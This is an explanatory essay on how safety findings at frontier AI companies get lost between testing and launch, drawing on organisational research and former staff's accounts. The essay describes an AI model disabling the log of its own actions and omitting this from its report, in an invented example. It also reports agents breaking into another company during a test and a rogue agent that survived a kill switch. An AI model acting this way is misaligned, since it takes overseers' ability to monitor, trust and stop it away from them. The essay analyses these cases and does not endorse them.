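# Why employees of AI companies find it hard to act on safety findings, and what research on hazardous industries says about it

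## What is the gap between stated and practised values, and where does a safety finding get stuck?

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, told his colleagues in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three have published commitments to safety while competing for customers and staff. Several researchers who left these companies have said that the competition makes the commitments hard to keep.

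A reader who has never worked at such a company can do little to check Sharma's sentence. He named no incident, and Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* called the letter "devoid of specifics". To test such a claim, one has to know what an organisation's values are when its words and conduct conflict, what evidence would distinguish an honest dilemma from a broken promise, and how a company decides to release a model. The release decision is where a safety finding (a test result, observation or analysis suggesting that a system or practice could cause serious harm) most visibly changes something or fails to.

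### Stated and practised values

In *Theory in Practice* (1974), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals learn, drew a widely used distinction between two kinds of "theories of action", which are rules of the form "in situation S, to bring about consequence C, do A". A person's espoused theory is the one they give when asked to explain how they would behave, and which they profess and would defend. Their theory-in-use is the one that governs what they do. A mismatch between the two doesn't prove hypocrisy, because the person "may or may not be aware of the incompatibility" (*Theory in Practice*, quoted in Gall's *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice*, 2001).

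A theory-in-use has to be inferred from behaviour. Argyris and Schön compared this to working out a language's grammar by listening to people talk. The observer proposes a rule, checks it against more speech, and revises it until it accounts for the regularities and the exceptions. An organisation's stated values are the principles it declares in its mission, policies and public promises. Its practised values are the priorities an observer can infer, in the same way, from what it decides, funds and rewards. A single launch is too little evidence to establish those priorities.

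In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Edgar Schein (2010) divided organisational culture into three levels. The top level is artifacts, which are everything a visitor can see or hear, including the office layout, the organisation chart and published lists of values. The next level is the beliefs and values that members profess. The deepest is basic assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they find any other conduct inconceivable. Schein likened these assumptions to theories-in-use. His example of a mismatch between professed values and assumptions was Hewlett-Packard, which professed consensus and teamwork while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

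Schein also described how a value becomes a bottom-level assumption. A leader proposes something, the group tries it, and after it has worked enough times, members forget it was ever a proposal. Beliefs that nobody can test may also become assumptions, but only because members keep confirming them to one another. If Schein was right, speed has an advantage over caution at an AI company even where the founders care equally about both. Each launch tests the belief that shipping quickly brings in customers, while almost nothing tests the belief that a particular precaution prevents a catastrophe. Catastrophes are rare, so the absence of one is little evidence that the precaution worked.

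### Conflict, gap and deception

Sharma's sentence could mean that the company had drifted from its founding principles, which is how The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* interpreted it. It could equally describe a company whose staff hold to those principles but keep facing choices in which the principles conflict.

That second situation is a value conflict, in which an organisation sincerely holds two aims, such as safety and speed, but cannot serve both. Such conflicts are ordinary because, as infed's *Chris Argyris* explains, people try to keep several things within tolerable limits at once, and almost any action affects more than one of them. At a frontier developer, both aims can even be about safety, if the leaders believe that only a company with a leading model can influence how its rivals behave. Evidence of a value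 conflict would include minutes or messages in which people weigh both aims and acknowledge what they are giving up, and a series of decisions in which safety sometimes takes priority.

A gap between stated and practised values shows when a company repeatedly sets aside the same value without changing how it states it. Budgets, promotions and the history of postponed launches are better evidence of this pattern than any one decision.

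Proving deception requires evidence of what particular people knew and intended, such as an internal message in which an executive admits that a public promise is empty. A broken promise alone isn't enough, since the person who made it may have meant it. In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the separation was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unplanned.

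People inside an organization may not notice a failure. In *The Reflective Practitioner*, Schön observed that when the theory an organization professes differs from the one it acts on, the same outcome can be an error under the first and what was expected under the second. An example is a launch that goes out on time because the testers cut their work short.

### Decoupling

Sociologists use the word "decoupling" both for formal policies that don't match daily practice and for practices that people follow faithfully without achieving the intended result.

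In *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many departments and procedures because governments, professions and funders expect them. Having them brings legitimacy and money whether or not the work improves. They included safety departments among their examples. The expected procedures often suit the work badly, so policy and practice drift apart. Strict enforcement would create a public record of the mismatch, so managers inspect lightly and leave specialists to sort problems out informally. Hospitals, in their example, count treatments and try to ignore cure rates. Meyer and Rowan thought this arrangement lasts because people act in good faith: staff and outsiders trust that the structure works and politely overlook signs that it does not.

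Share buybacks are a clear example of this gap. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations came under pressure to show that they had their managers under control, and many adopted programmes to buy back their own stock. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac followed these programmes over six years and found that some companies carried them out while others kept them largely as symbols.

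In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued that a different gap, between means and ends, had become more common and more consequential. In this form, an organisation does what its policy requires, but the policy has little effect on the goal. Outsiders now demand transparency, which makes it harder for an organisation to ignore its own policies. Bromley and Powell expected organisations with this gap to grow more complicated internally, to keep reforming themselves, and often to divert resources from their core goals.

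Sustainability labels for timber, fish or coffee show how this happens. A certified producer can follow every rule while nobody can say with confidence whether the forest or the workers are better off. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, noted that some studies of such standards had found benefits, some only modest benefits, and others no correlation or a negative one. He argued that standard-setters who fear cheating write concrete, uniform rules with strong incentives attached, but such rules work poorly where causes are tangled and local conditions vary. Closing the gap between policy and practice can therefore widen the gap between means and ends.

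AI safety has the same difficulty with measurement. A developer could run every test its policy requires, publish the results, and still miss a danger the tests did not cover. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) judged, on similar grounds, that corporate AI ethics was a good candidate for means-ends decoupling. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. The interviewees worked mostly on problems such as fairness, and many others declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The study is good evidence of how concerns stall in technology companies, but weak evidence of how often they stall at a frontier developer.

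### Safety culture and safety climate

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's everyday choices. Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how much safety counts in their organisation, an idea Griffin and Curcuruto trace to the psychologist Dov Zohar in 1980. Researchers measure climate with questionnaires. Schein regarded it as a product of the culture's underlying assumptions, which questionnaires do not reach.

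Researchers have often confused safety culture with safety climate. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) pointed out that much of the literature that appears to be about culture is actually about climate. Climate is still worth measuring because it predicts unsafe events. It also changes after them, so a poor score after an accident may be partly a result of the accident. A staff survey would measure an AI company's climate within weeks, but to learn about its culture, someone would have to watch what people do when a safety warning conflicts with a launch date.

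### How a frontier developer decides on a release

The large developers follow a broadly similar process, though they differ in detail and often revise their rules. During and after training, staff run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Some are automated question sets, and in others people try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Staff compare the results with the company's safety framework, its written policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. For instance, a model that could give real help to someone building a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards than one that could not. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to senior executives, who decide. When it releases the model, the company usually publishes a system card,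 which describes the tests, their results and the safeguards.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leadership. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. The people closest to the evidence therefore advise a decision-maker who is also responsible for revenue and the launch date.

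### The five steps, and an invented example

For a safety finding to make a difference, someone has to notice and report it. People with influence then have to understand what it implies. The finding has to be able to change the decision, and someone has to carry that decision out.

In this invented case, a company plans to release a model on a Friday. On the Monday before, testers put the model in charge of a simulated office network and ask it to repair a failed backup. In 3 of 40 runs, the model switches off the log that records its own actions, makes the repair, and does not mention the log in its report. An earlier version did this in none of 40 runs. People could reasonably disagree about how worrying this is. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2 to about 20 per cent. If the two versions behaved alike, all three of these runs would still fall in the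 newer version's batch by chance about one time in eight.

In each version of the story below, the model goes out on Friday and everyone acts in good faith.

**Noticing.** The test software counts a run as a success if the backup works afterwards. The backup works after all three odd runs, so they enter the results table as successes. The engineer on duty has dozens of tests to check, so she sensibly reads only the transcripts of failed runs and never opens these three.

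**Reporting.** Perhaps she does open them. A wrong permission setting in the same test network caused a false alarm last month, so she wants to rule that out before she troubles anyone. Her rerun joins a queue behind other pre-launch jobs and finishes on Saturday. Checking a result before announcing it is good scientific practice, but here it uses up the four days. She has another reason to wait if her team tends to ridicule false alarms.

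A safety finding can get lost in summaries even if an employee reports it at once. Her manager writes "logging anomaly in one agent test, rerun under way" in the daily summary. The head of safety condenses nine such summaries into "minor test issues, none blocking". Each line is defensible on its own, but the advisory group reads only the head of safety's version.

**Deciding.** Now suppose the group gets the full account on Tuesday. The company's framework has thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but this result crosses neither, so no rule determines what to do next. The group recommends a week's delay. The executive considers the uncertain numbers, a rival's launch and the promises to customers, and keeps the original date.

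Whether this counts as a failure depends on which result, if any, would have stopped the launch, and somebody could have asked that beforehand. If odd behaviour in 20 of the 40 runs would have stopped it, then someone weighed the finding against other values and decided to launch, perhaps correctly. If no result could have changed the date, the meeting was a formality. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed described situations close to the second case. They lacked the authority to require changes before a launch, and product teams often consulted them only after a model was trained. A former intern at one large company recalled that his team had to show that leaving a product alone would cost more money than restraining it, and that he saw no evidence that strong while he was there.

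In the last version, the finding gets stuck when the decision is carried out. The executive agrees to launch on condition that engineers first install an alarm that goes off whenever the model disables a log. By Thursday night they have it running in the company's own app. The service through which other businesses use the model needs a different alarm, which they plan to finish the following week. On Monday a reorganisation moves both engineers to the next model, and the second alarm remains unfinished. Frequent reorganisations also disrupted the work of Ali's interviewees; the same intern had three bosses in three months. The system card lists the alarm as in place because a colleague completed the card on Wednesday from the agreed plan, so the company's practice differs from its stated policy even though nobody has lied. Even if the engineers had installed the alarm everywhere, it might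 have recognised only one of several ways to disable a log, and the company would have met its own condition in full without removing the danger.

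## What have researchers who left AI companies said about values and decisions?

Most researchers who resign from frontier developers describe pressure they felt across many decisions. Few follow a single safety finding from the test to the launch meeting, as the invented example did. Former OpenAI staff have written mainly about the pace of launches, how computing power was divided, and the search for revenue. Former Anthropic staff have written more about competition, and about how the wish to stay ahead affects people who joined the company to make AI safer. Two Google DeepMind researchers who left in the late summer of 2026 worried more about the whole field than about their employer.

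Each person's job affected what they could have seen. Someone who writes safety reports reads test results for many launches. A researcher who trains new models may know little about those tests but hears how colleagues talk about the risks. Neither necessarily attends the meeting where executives set a launch date.

### Pace and resources at OpenAI

Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. He also co-led its Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to keep systems more intelligent than humans acting in line with human values. He resigned in May 2024 and explained why on X. His main charge was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*).

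Leike called building such systems inherently dangerous but did not object to it. He said that OpenAI had to become "a safety-first AGI company". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most tasks.) He soon resumed the same kind of research at Anthropic, a competitor. By the end of the year he was co-leading its Alignment Science team, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

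Leike's most concrete complaint was that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. Fortune later reported that the team never received the 20 per cent share that OpenAI had promised. Experiments on large models need the same scarce chips that a company uses to train its next product and serve its customers, so how the company divides them is a good indication of the values it acts on. A shortage alone doesn't show that a company put other work ahead of safety, since a fast-growing company can leave every team short. It would also help to know how far the product teams fell below their own allocations. But a company's failure to keep a specific promise is stronger evidence than a general complaint about a shortage.

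Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied at the time that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. He later explained the departures of safety researchers differently, telling The New Yorker that his "vibes" did not suit much of the traditional work on AI safety, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. He also defended his changes of position, saying that some people want a leader who takes a view and sticks to it, but that AI changes too quickly for that.

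In 2019 Altman publicly warned against releasing all of GPT-2, an early language model, but a few years later he was giving everyone free access to far more capable ones. A critic could say that OpenAI dropped its caution once there was money to be made. Altman could answer that the company had learned how little harm a weak model does. That answer is less convincing about the Superalignment team's computing power, because the problem OpenAI had given the team remained unsolved.

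Other people who left OpenAI that year made few accusations against it. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for AGI, wrote in October 2024 that he could be more effective outside the company. Rosie Campbell, who had led its Policy Frontiers team, said nearly the same when she left after him, and mentioned that OpenAI had dissolved the AGI Readiness team in the meantime. Their departures show that OpenAI was reorganising its safety work, but neither said it had ignored a warning.

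A more recent account is David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", which The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026. Robinson was OpenAI's safety transparency lead and had spent three and a half years at the company. According to The Indian Express, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards in response. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he acknowledged the company had "thrived by trial and error". There is a good case for the method, because millions of users will find faults that a test team never thought of, and the company can correct minor faults, such as a rude answer or a wrong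 date, the same week.

It works as long as people notice the errors and can recover from them. Robinson argued that both conditions disappear as AI systems become more capable. He wrote that an irreversible loss of control over an AI system would do more harm than any single reactor meltdown, yet AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than the nuclear industry. He also thought that researchers could not yet be sure a model would make safe choices when nobody was watching it, so some errors could go unseen.

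Mint quoted Robinson as saying that companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields. He also said that before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's, researchers need new science to ensure that such models behave safely when unobserved. The second change is much harder to make. A company could hire people from aviation and nuclear power within months, but nobody can plan when a scientific discovery will happen, so waiting for one could delay the next generation of models for years.

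Robinson blamed the culture rather than his former colleagues, who he wrote "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". In that culture, people who have succeeded through extreme confidence start from "unimpeded optimism" that they can solve problems as they arise. As evidence, he cited public failures, including the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* also reports a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. According to the same article, Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but found this next to impossible because the company was moving so fast. If that is right, the launch schedule limits the time staff have to argue about the schedule itself, as well as the time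 for testing.

OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". It said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and in the same week it had shelved a planned launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

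That example is evidence against any claim that OpenAI never puts safety before a launch. It is weaker evidence against Robinson's complaint that the company waits for a problem to appear before it acts, because a pause in response to an incident fits his description. Shelving a model before release is a better counterexample, since testing revealed the fault before the public used the model, although OpenAI had already built the system by then.

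### Revenue

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the company's decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. She explained why in a New York Times essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

People tell ChatGPT about their medical fears, their relationships and their worries about work, and Hitzig called the record of these conversations an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She argued that building an advertising business on that archive could give OpenAI a reason to shape users' behaviour in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* also quoted her warning that the erosion of the company's principles in pursuit of engagement "may already be underway".

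OpenAI had said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, Hitzig argued that the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She did not accuse it of having broken its promises. A rule against letting advertisers influence answers costs the company nothing while advertising brings in no money. Once a large part of the budget depends on advertising, the revenue lost to each restriction can be calculated, while the benefit to users remains hard to measure.

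Hitzig was therefore making a forecast that later events can test. If OpenAI keeps its rules after advertising becomes important to its income, she was wrong about the strength of the incentive. If it relaxes them in steps, each with a reasonable explanation, her account will look better than it could in February 2026. She was writing about manipulation and dependence among ordinary users, and Robinson about losing control of a machine, but both thought that OpenAI's sincere promises would give way to whatever was paying for the company's growth.

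Another former OpenAI employee, Tom Cunningham, studied the economic effects of AI and left without a public farewell. According to Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he sent colleagues a message before leaving that accused the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm and discouraging it from publishing research on AI's negative effects. If he was right, commercial interests influenced which results outsiders could read, as well as launch decisions.

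Tech Brew also relayed a Wall Street Journal report about Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026. She had opposed a planned ChatGPT mode for adult conversations and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI reportedly fired her over an allegation of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Her objections came before the firing, but that doesn't show they caused it.

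### Values under pressure at Anthropic

In his two years at Anthropic, Sharma studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and wrote one of the first AI safety cases, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. He also developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and helped put them into the product, so Anthropic acted on his research in at least that area.

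His letter is warmer than its reputation. He praised his colleagues' sincere wish to do well in a difficult situation, their "willingness to make difficult decisions and stand for what is good", and the kindness of the company's culture. He also wrote that it is hard to let values govern actions, and that he had seen this in himself, in the organisation and in society at large. He put himself first in that list, which suggests that he did not mean to accuse Anthropic of abandoning its principles.

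He was a little more specific about the organisation, writing that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not say what the pressures were or how often people gave in to them. A company can face such pressures and mostly resist them, and the "difficult decisions" he admired may have been occasions when this one did. Taken alone, the letter fits the ordinary value conflict better than it fits a gap between stated and practised values.

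In a footnote to that phrase, Sharma explained that he had written about the matter in more detail in two internal documents. One was about planning for uncertain and dangerous futures, and the other was called *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*. He said he would have liked to share both, but confidentiality agreements prevented him. The vagueness for which journalists criticised him was therefore partly a result of those agreements. The documents may contain particular decisions, with dates and reasons, or they may argue in general terms as the letter does.

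The second document's title matches his efforts "to help us live our values via internal transparency mechanisms", which he was especially proud of among his recent work. He didn't describe the mechanisms, but a person who spends his last months on internal transparency presumably believes that colleagues can't see enough of how the company reaches its decisions, or can't hold anyone to them. He was able to do that work inside Anthropic and left thanking people for their trust, which suggests that the company tolerated criticism. He didn't say whether the mechanisms changed any decision.

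Anthropic later described the same difficulty. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press article from that September, that the company had announced measures to put safety ahead of speed "when the two are in tension". Anthropic thereby conceded that the two aims do conflict and said that safety should take priority. Sharma had asked in the letter whether people keep to such a rule under pressure.

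### Competition

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, and he had no special role in testing their safety. According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of AI companies, he joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and left after four months.

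At first the work had felt to him much like any other mathematical research, with the philosophical and strategic questions left to other people. By the end he was frightened of the models his colleagues were about to train, or if not those, the generation after them. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. Huamani reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

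*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's text. Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "Neither company is acting responsibly", and accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself. He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives and senior researchers spoke more mildly to the press than in private.

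He then addressed the objection that people who believed this would stop, giving a different explanation for each of his two employers. He said many staff at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Staff at Anthropic, he said, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. On Coxon's account, more information about the risks might change minds at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic, where people already accept the danger and see it as a reason to continue.

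Two senior Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported Marks as saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

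Hubinger and Marks supported only part of what Coxon wrote. Both confirmed that people inside the companies believe AI could cause human extinction, and Marks gave the same explanation for why they carry on. Their testimony is useful because both had something to lose by giving it. Hubinger didn't endorse Coxon's verdict that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. He said that the company was "trying its best" and, as Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* reported, stressed that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence that might emerge from AI systems improving themselves.

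Less senior staff seem to have found Coxon's posts familiar. The New York Times saw messages from an Anthropic company chat in which one employee wrote that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying", and another that he had taken "the group chat public". Six of the newspaper's sources said that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, according to its report, which The Straits Times carried as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he told an interviewer that he had disclosed no company secrets and had only said in public what researchers discuss in private.

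Neither company responded immediately to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and on 12 September he published an essay calling for the industry to slow its improvement of AI models. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips these models run on, admired Coxon's courage but questioned his predictions and called talk of armageddon irresponsible.

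Amodei and Altman agreed with much of the accusation, which is unusual for the people accused, but in doing so they also moved the fault from their own companies to the competition among all of them. Companies face real obstacles to leaving that competition. The Times reported that they feared breaking antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to pause, and that Chinese firms had produced competitive models. Amodei's and Altman's companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and their future shareholders will presumably expect growth. But a promise to slow down if the others do commits a company to nothing until the others agree. Coxon thought that the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement among American companies more likely, though he doubted that the world was on course to prevent a global race and thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

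Josh Engels, who worked on Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, left in August 2026 for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI systems for dangerous capabilities. He wrote on 12 September that he had enjoyed his work and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. His reason was "how high I think the stakes are right now". The Indian Express's *‘We need more time’* reported that he saw "a terrifying chance" that AI would cause immense harm within five years.

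Engels wanted companies to pace development so that capabilities would not outrun researchers' ability to align the models, and so that people would know how well aligned existing models are. He was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such systems stay aligned as they improve. At METR he planned to study where misalignment arises during training and whether current precautions are enough. Researchers can do such work inside an AI developer, and he had been doing safety work at DeepMind, so his move suggests that he thought the research would count for more coming from an independent body. He did not say that DeepMind had stopped him from doing it.

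Bilal Chughtai, who had also worked on AGI safety at DeepMind, announced his resignation on 14 September. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* reported that he too feared where the technology was heading by default, and called on companies to slow down, be more open and coordinate. Neither man described a dispute with a manager or a launch that went ahead against advice.

### How staying ahead becomes a duty

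Coxon explained in one sentence why people at Anthropic keep going, and Shaya Zarkesh set out the reasoning at length. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, did research on training models to use computers, and came to lead an internal team that built infrastructure for researchers. He resigned in the late summer of 2026. In his open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December, he wrote that he had left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

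He still thinks Anthropic's founders sincerely believed that the world would be better off if the people developing AGI understood its risks and would make real sacrifices to avoid them. He also thinks the company recruits altruistic people, and he is confident that Amodei cares deeply about the world.

If an employee accepts this premise and concludes that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead seems to protect everyone. By this reasoning, a safety principle that slows the company down reduces safety as well as costing money, because the delay could give a worse competitor the lead. This makes compromising on the principle easier to justify, and the people who do so can feel that they are acting responsibly.

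A hypothetical calculation shows how strong this reasoning can be. In this example, an employee thinks AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if a rival leads and a 10 per cent chance if her own company does. Skipping a lengthy test would raise her company's chance of leading by 5 percentage points, which would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point (5 per cent of the 10-point difference). She should therefore be willing to skip the test if doing so adds less risk than that. If she put the rival's figure at 12 per cent, the reduction would be only a tenth of a point, and she could justify far fewer shortcuts. The risk she will accept depends largely on how much more dangerous she thinks it would be for a rival to lead.

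Her calculation also assumes that the rival does nothing in return. If an employee there holds the same beliefs with the companies reversed and also skips a test, neither company gains a lead, but both shortcuts still add danger.

Zarkesh reported that he saw the effects at Anthropic. He was gradually disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might cause the company to fall behind. He described the same tendency in its strategy. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Over time, he wrote, people there came to think it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement.

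He gave two examples of competition overriding safety policies at Anthropic. The company removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions, and it reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which an AI company doesn't keep a customer's data after answering a request. Business customers value the arrangement for privacy, but stored conversations can help a company detect misuse, so the reversal can look like Anthropic putting customers' wishes ahead of safety. Someone who cares more about privacy could reasonably think the reversal was right.

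Much of Anthropic's justification for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust others to lead. Zarkesh argued in the letter that this gives the company an incentive to stay pessimistic about its competitors' intentions, especially those of Altman and OpenAI. If people at Anthropic became more charitable towards OpenAI, they would find it harder to defend their own acceleration on safety grounds.

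Zarkesh thought that individuals feel the same pull. People whose identity rests on doing good find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and he wrote that the thought had deeply unsettled him. A bias is also harder to notice when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share it. He said he didn't see the full extent of his motivated reasoning until he had left and had hundreds of conversations with employees of other companies, people in AI safety and journalists.

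Zarkesh then applied this to negotiations between the companies. He argued that an agreement to slow down needs a way to measure how fast each company is moving, and that it also needs trust, because even outside evaluators will leave room for judgement. OpenAI had recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and so give rivals a rough idea of how fast its underlying models are improving. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", but admitted that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may favour it out of self-interest. Any mechanism will meet reasonable objections, and he feared that people at Anthropic could no longer tell whether an objection came from concern for safety or from the wish to stay ahead.

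Zarkesh credited Anthropic with setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and making AI's risks better known. He accepted that a competitive position gives a company influence over the rest of the industry. He also listed sacrifices that Anthropic had made without waiting for anyone else. It had brought in external evaluators, delayed its next frontier pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. But he thought Anthropic had accelerated the race by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He believed it had also sped up Chinese development through distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's.

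The delayed training run is the best evidence against a strong version of his argument. If staying ahead had become an overriding duty, we would expect the company to have refused to delay. Zarkesh claimed only that the bar for such decisions is high, which is consistent with an occasional delay. His argument also doesn't show that Anthropic's low opinion of its rivals is wrong, since a company can have a motive for believing something true. If Anthropic is much more careful than the others, staying near the front may be the right policy, and the invented employee's calculation supports it.

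The belief is dangerous whether or not it is true, because ordinary events hardly test it. Nobody can observe what a rival would have done with the lead. Anthropic's staff will see each improvement in its position as a gain for safety, and they can see each objection to its speed as an argument for letting someone worse win. 不懂经 described a related problem at both Anthropic and OpenAI as a "moral debt". The companies justify risks today by the good they will do once they have more power, but they gain that power by advancing the technology they say is dangerous, so the time to repay the debt keeps getting later.

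### Specific decisions and general conditions

As far as the public record shows, none of these seven people has identified a specific safety finding that managers saw, understood and overrode. But their accounts differ considerably in how much an outsider can check.

Leike and Zarkesh come closest to naming decisions. Whether OpenAI gave the Superalignment team its promised share of computing power is a factual question, and Anthropic's changes to its pause commitment and data policy are on record. But these decisions were about resources and rules, and none involved a test result. Robinson named events, including the Hugging Face attack, that show safeguards failed. They would show that anyone overrode a finding only if someone had warned of the danger beforehand, and the reports of his essay in Mint, The Indian Express and Tom's Hardware mention no such warning. He did write safety reports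 for years, so he was well placed to see how quickly launches followed one another.

Hitzig described an incentive and predicted where it would lead. Coxon and Engels described a race, and a science that is not ready for what the competitors are building. These accounts don't depend on what happened in any particular meeting. Sharma described pressure inside one company, and he is known to have given details only in his two documents.

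Two cases outside the seven, Cunningham's complaint about unpublished research and Beiermeister's objections to a product, are closer to the invented example because each concerns identifiable work on which the company made a decision. Both became public through brief press reports, and OpenAI's dispute with Beiermeister is about something else. In the interviews behind the 不懂经 article, employees made a similar but more general complaint that their leaders listened carefully and promised to change, then did not act. If they are right, the obstruction comes after employees report a concern, when it should affect a decision.

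The researchers gave few specifics, but this is only weak evidence that they had none to give. Sharma's agreements kept him from sharing his documents, and Coxon chose not to reveal secrets. A former employee who respects confidentiality can describe a company's atmosphere quite freely, but the test result, the recommendation and the name of the person who rejected it are the details most likely to be confidential.

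## Do other kinds of evidence support the departing researchers?

People who resign over safety are a poor sample of the people who work at AI companies. An employee who thinks her company handles risks well has no reason to leave over them, and if she leaves for a better job, newspapers are unlikely to ask her about it. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 employees resign with public warnings. All 10 would sound alarmed whether 20 of their colleagues agreed with them or 600, so an outsider can learn from their letters what the complaint is, but almost nothing about how many people share it.

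A person's next job may also affect what they say about the last one. Leike went to Anthropic, which gains recruits if people believe that OpenAI neglects safety. Engels went to METR, whose work is in more demand if people doubt that developers can test their own models. But Leike may have chosen Anthropic because of what he had seen at OpenAI, and the public record doesn't show whether his opinion or the move came first.

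Coxon's critics questioned how much he could have seen. A column in The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, worked out that he had spent at most five months at Anthropic, and scorned how quickly an entry-level employee had become a whistleblower. It is fair to give his judgement of Anthropic less weight than that of Zarkesh, who stayed for almost two years. But the same column noted that Coxon had worked at OpenAI for about three years, so the objection hardly applies to what he said about OpenAI.

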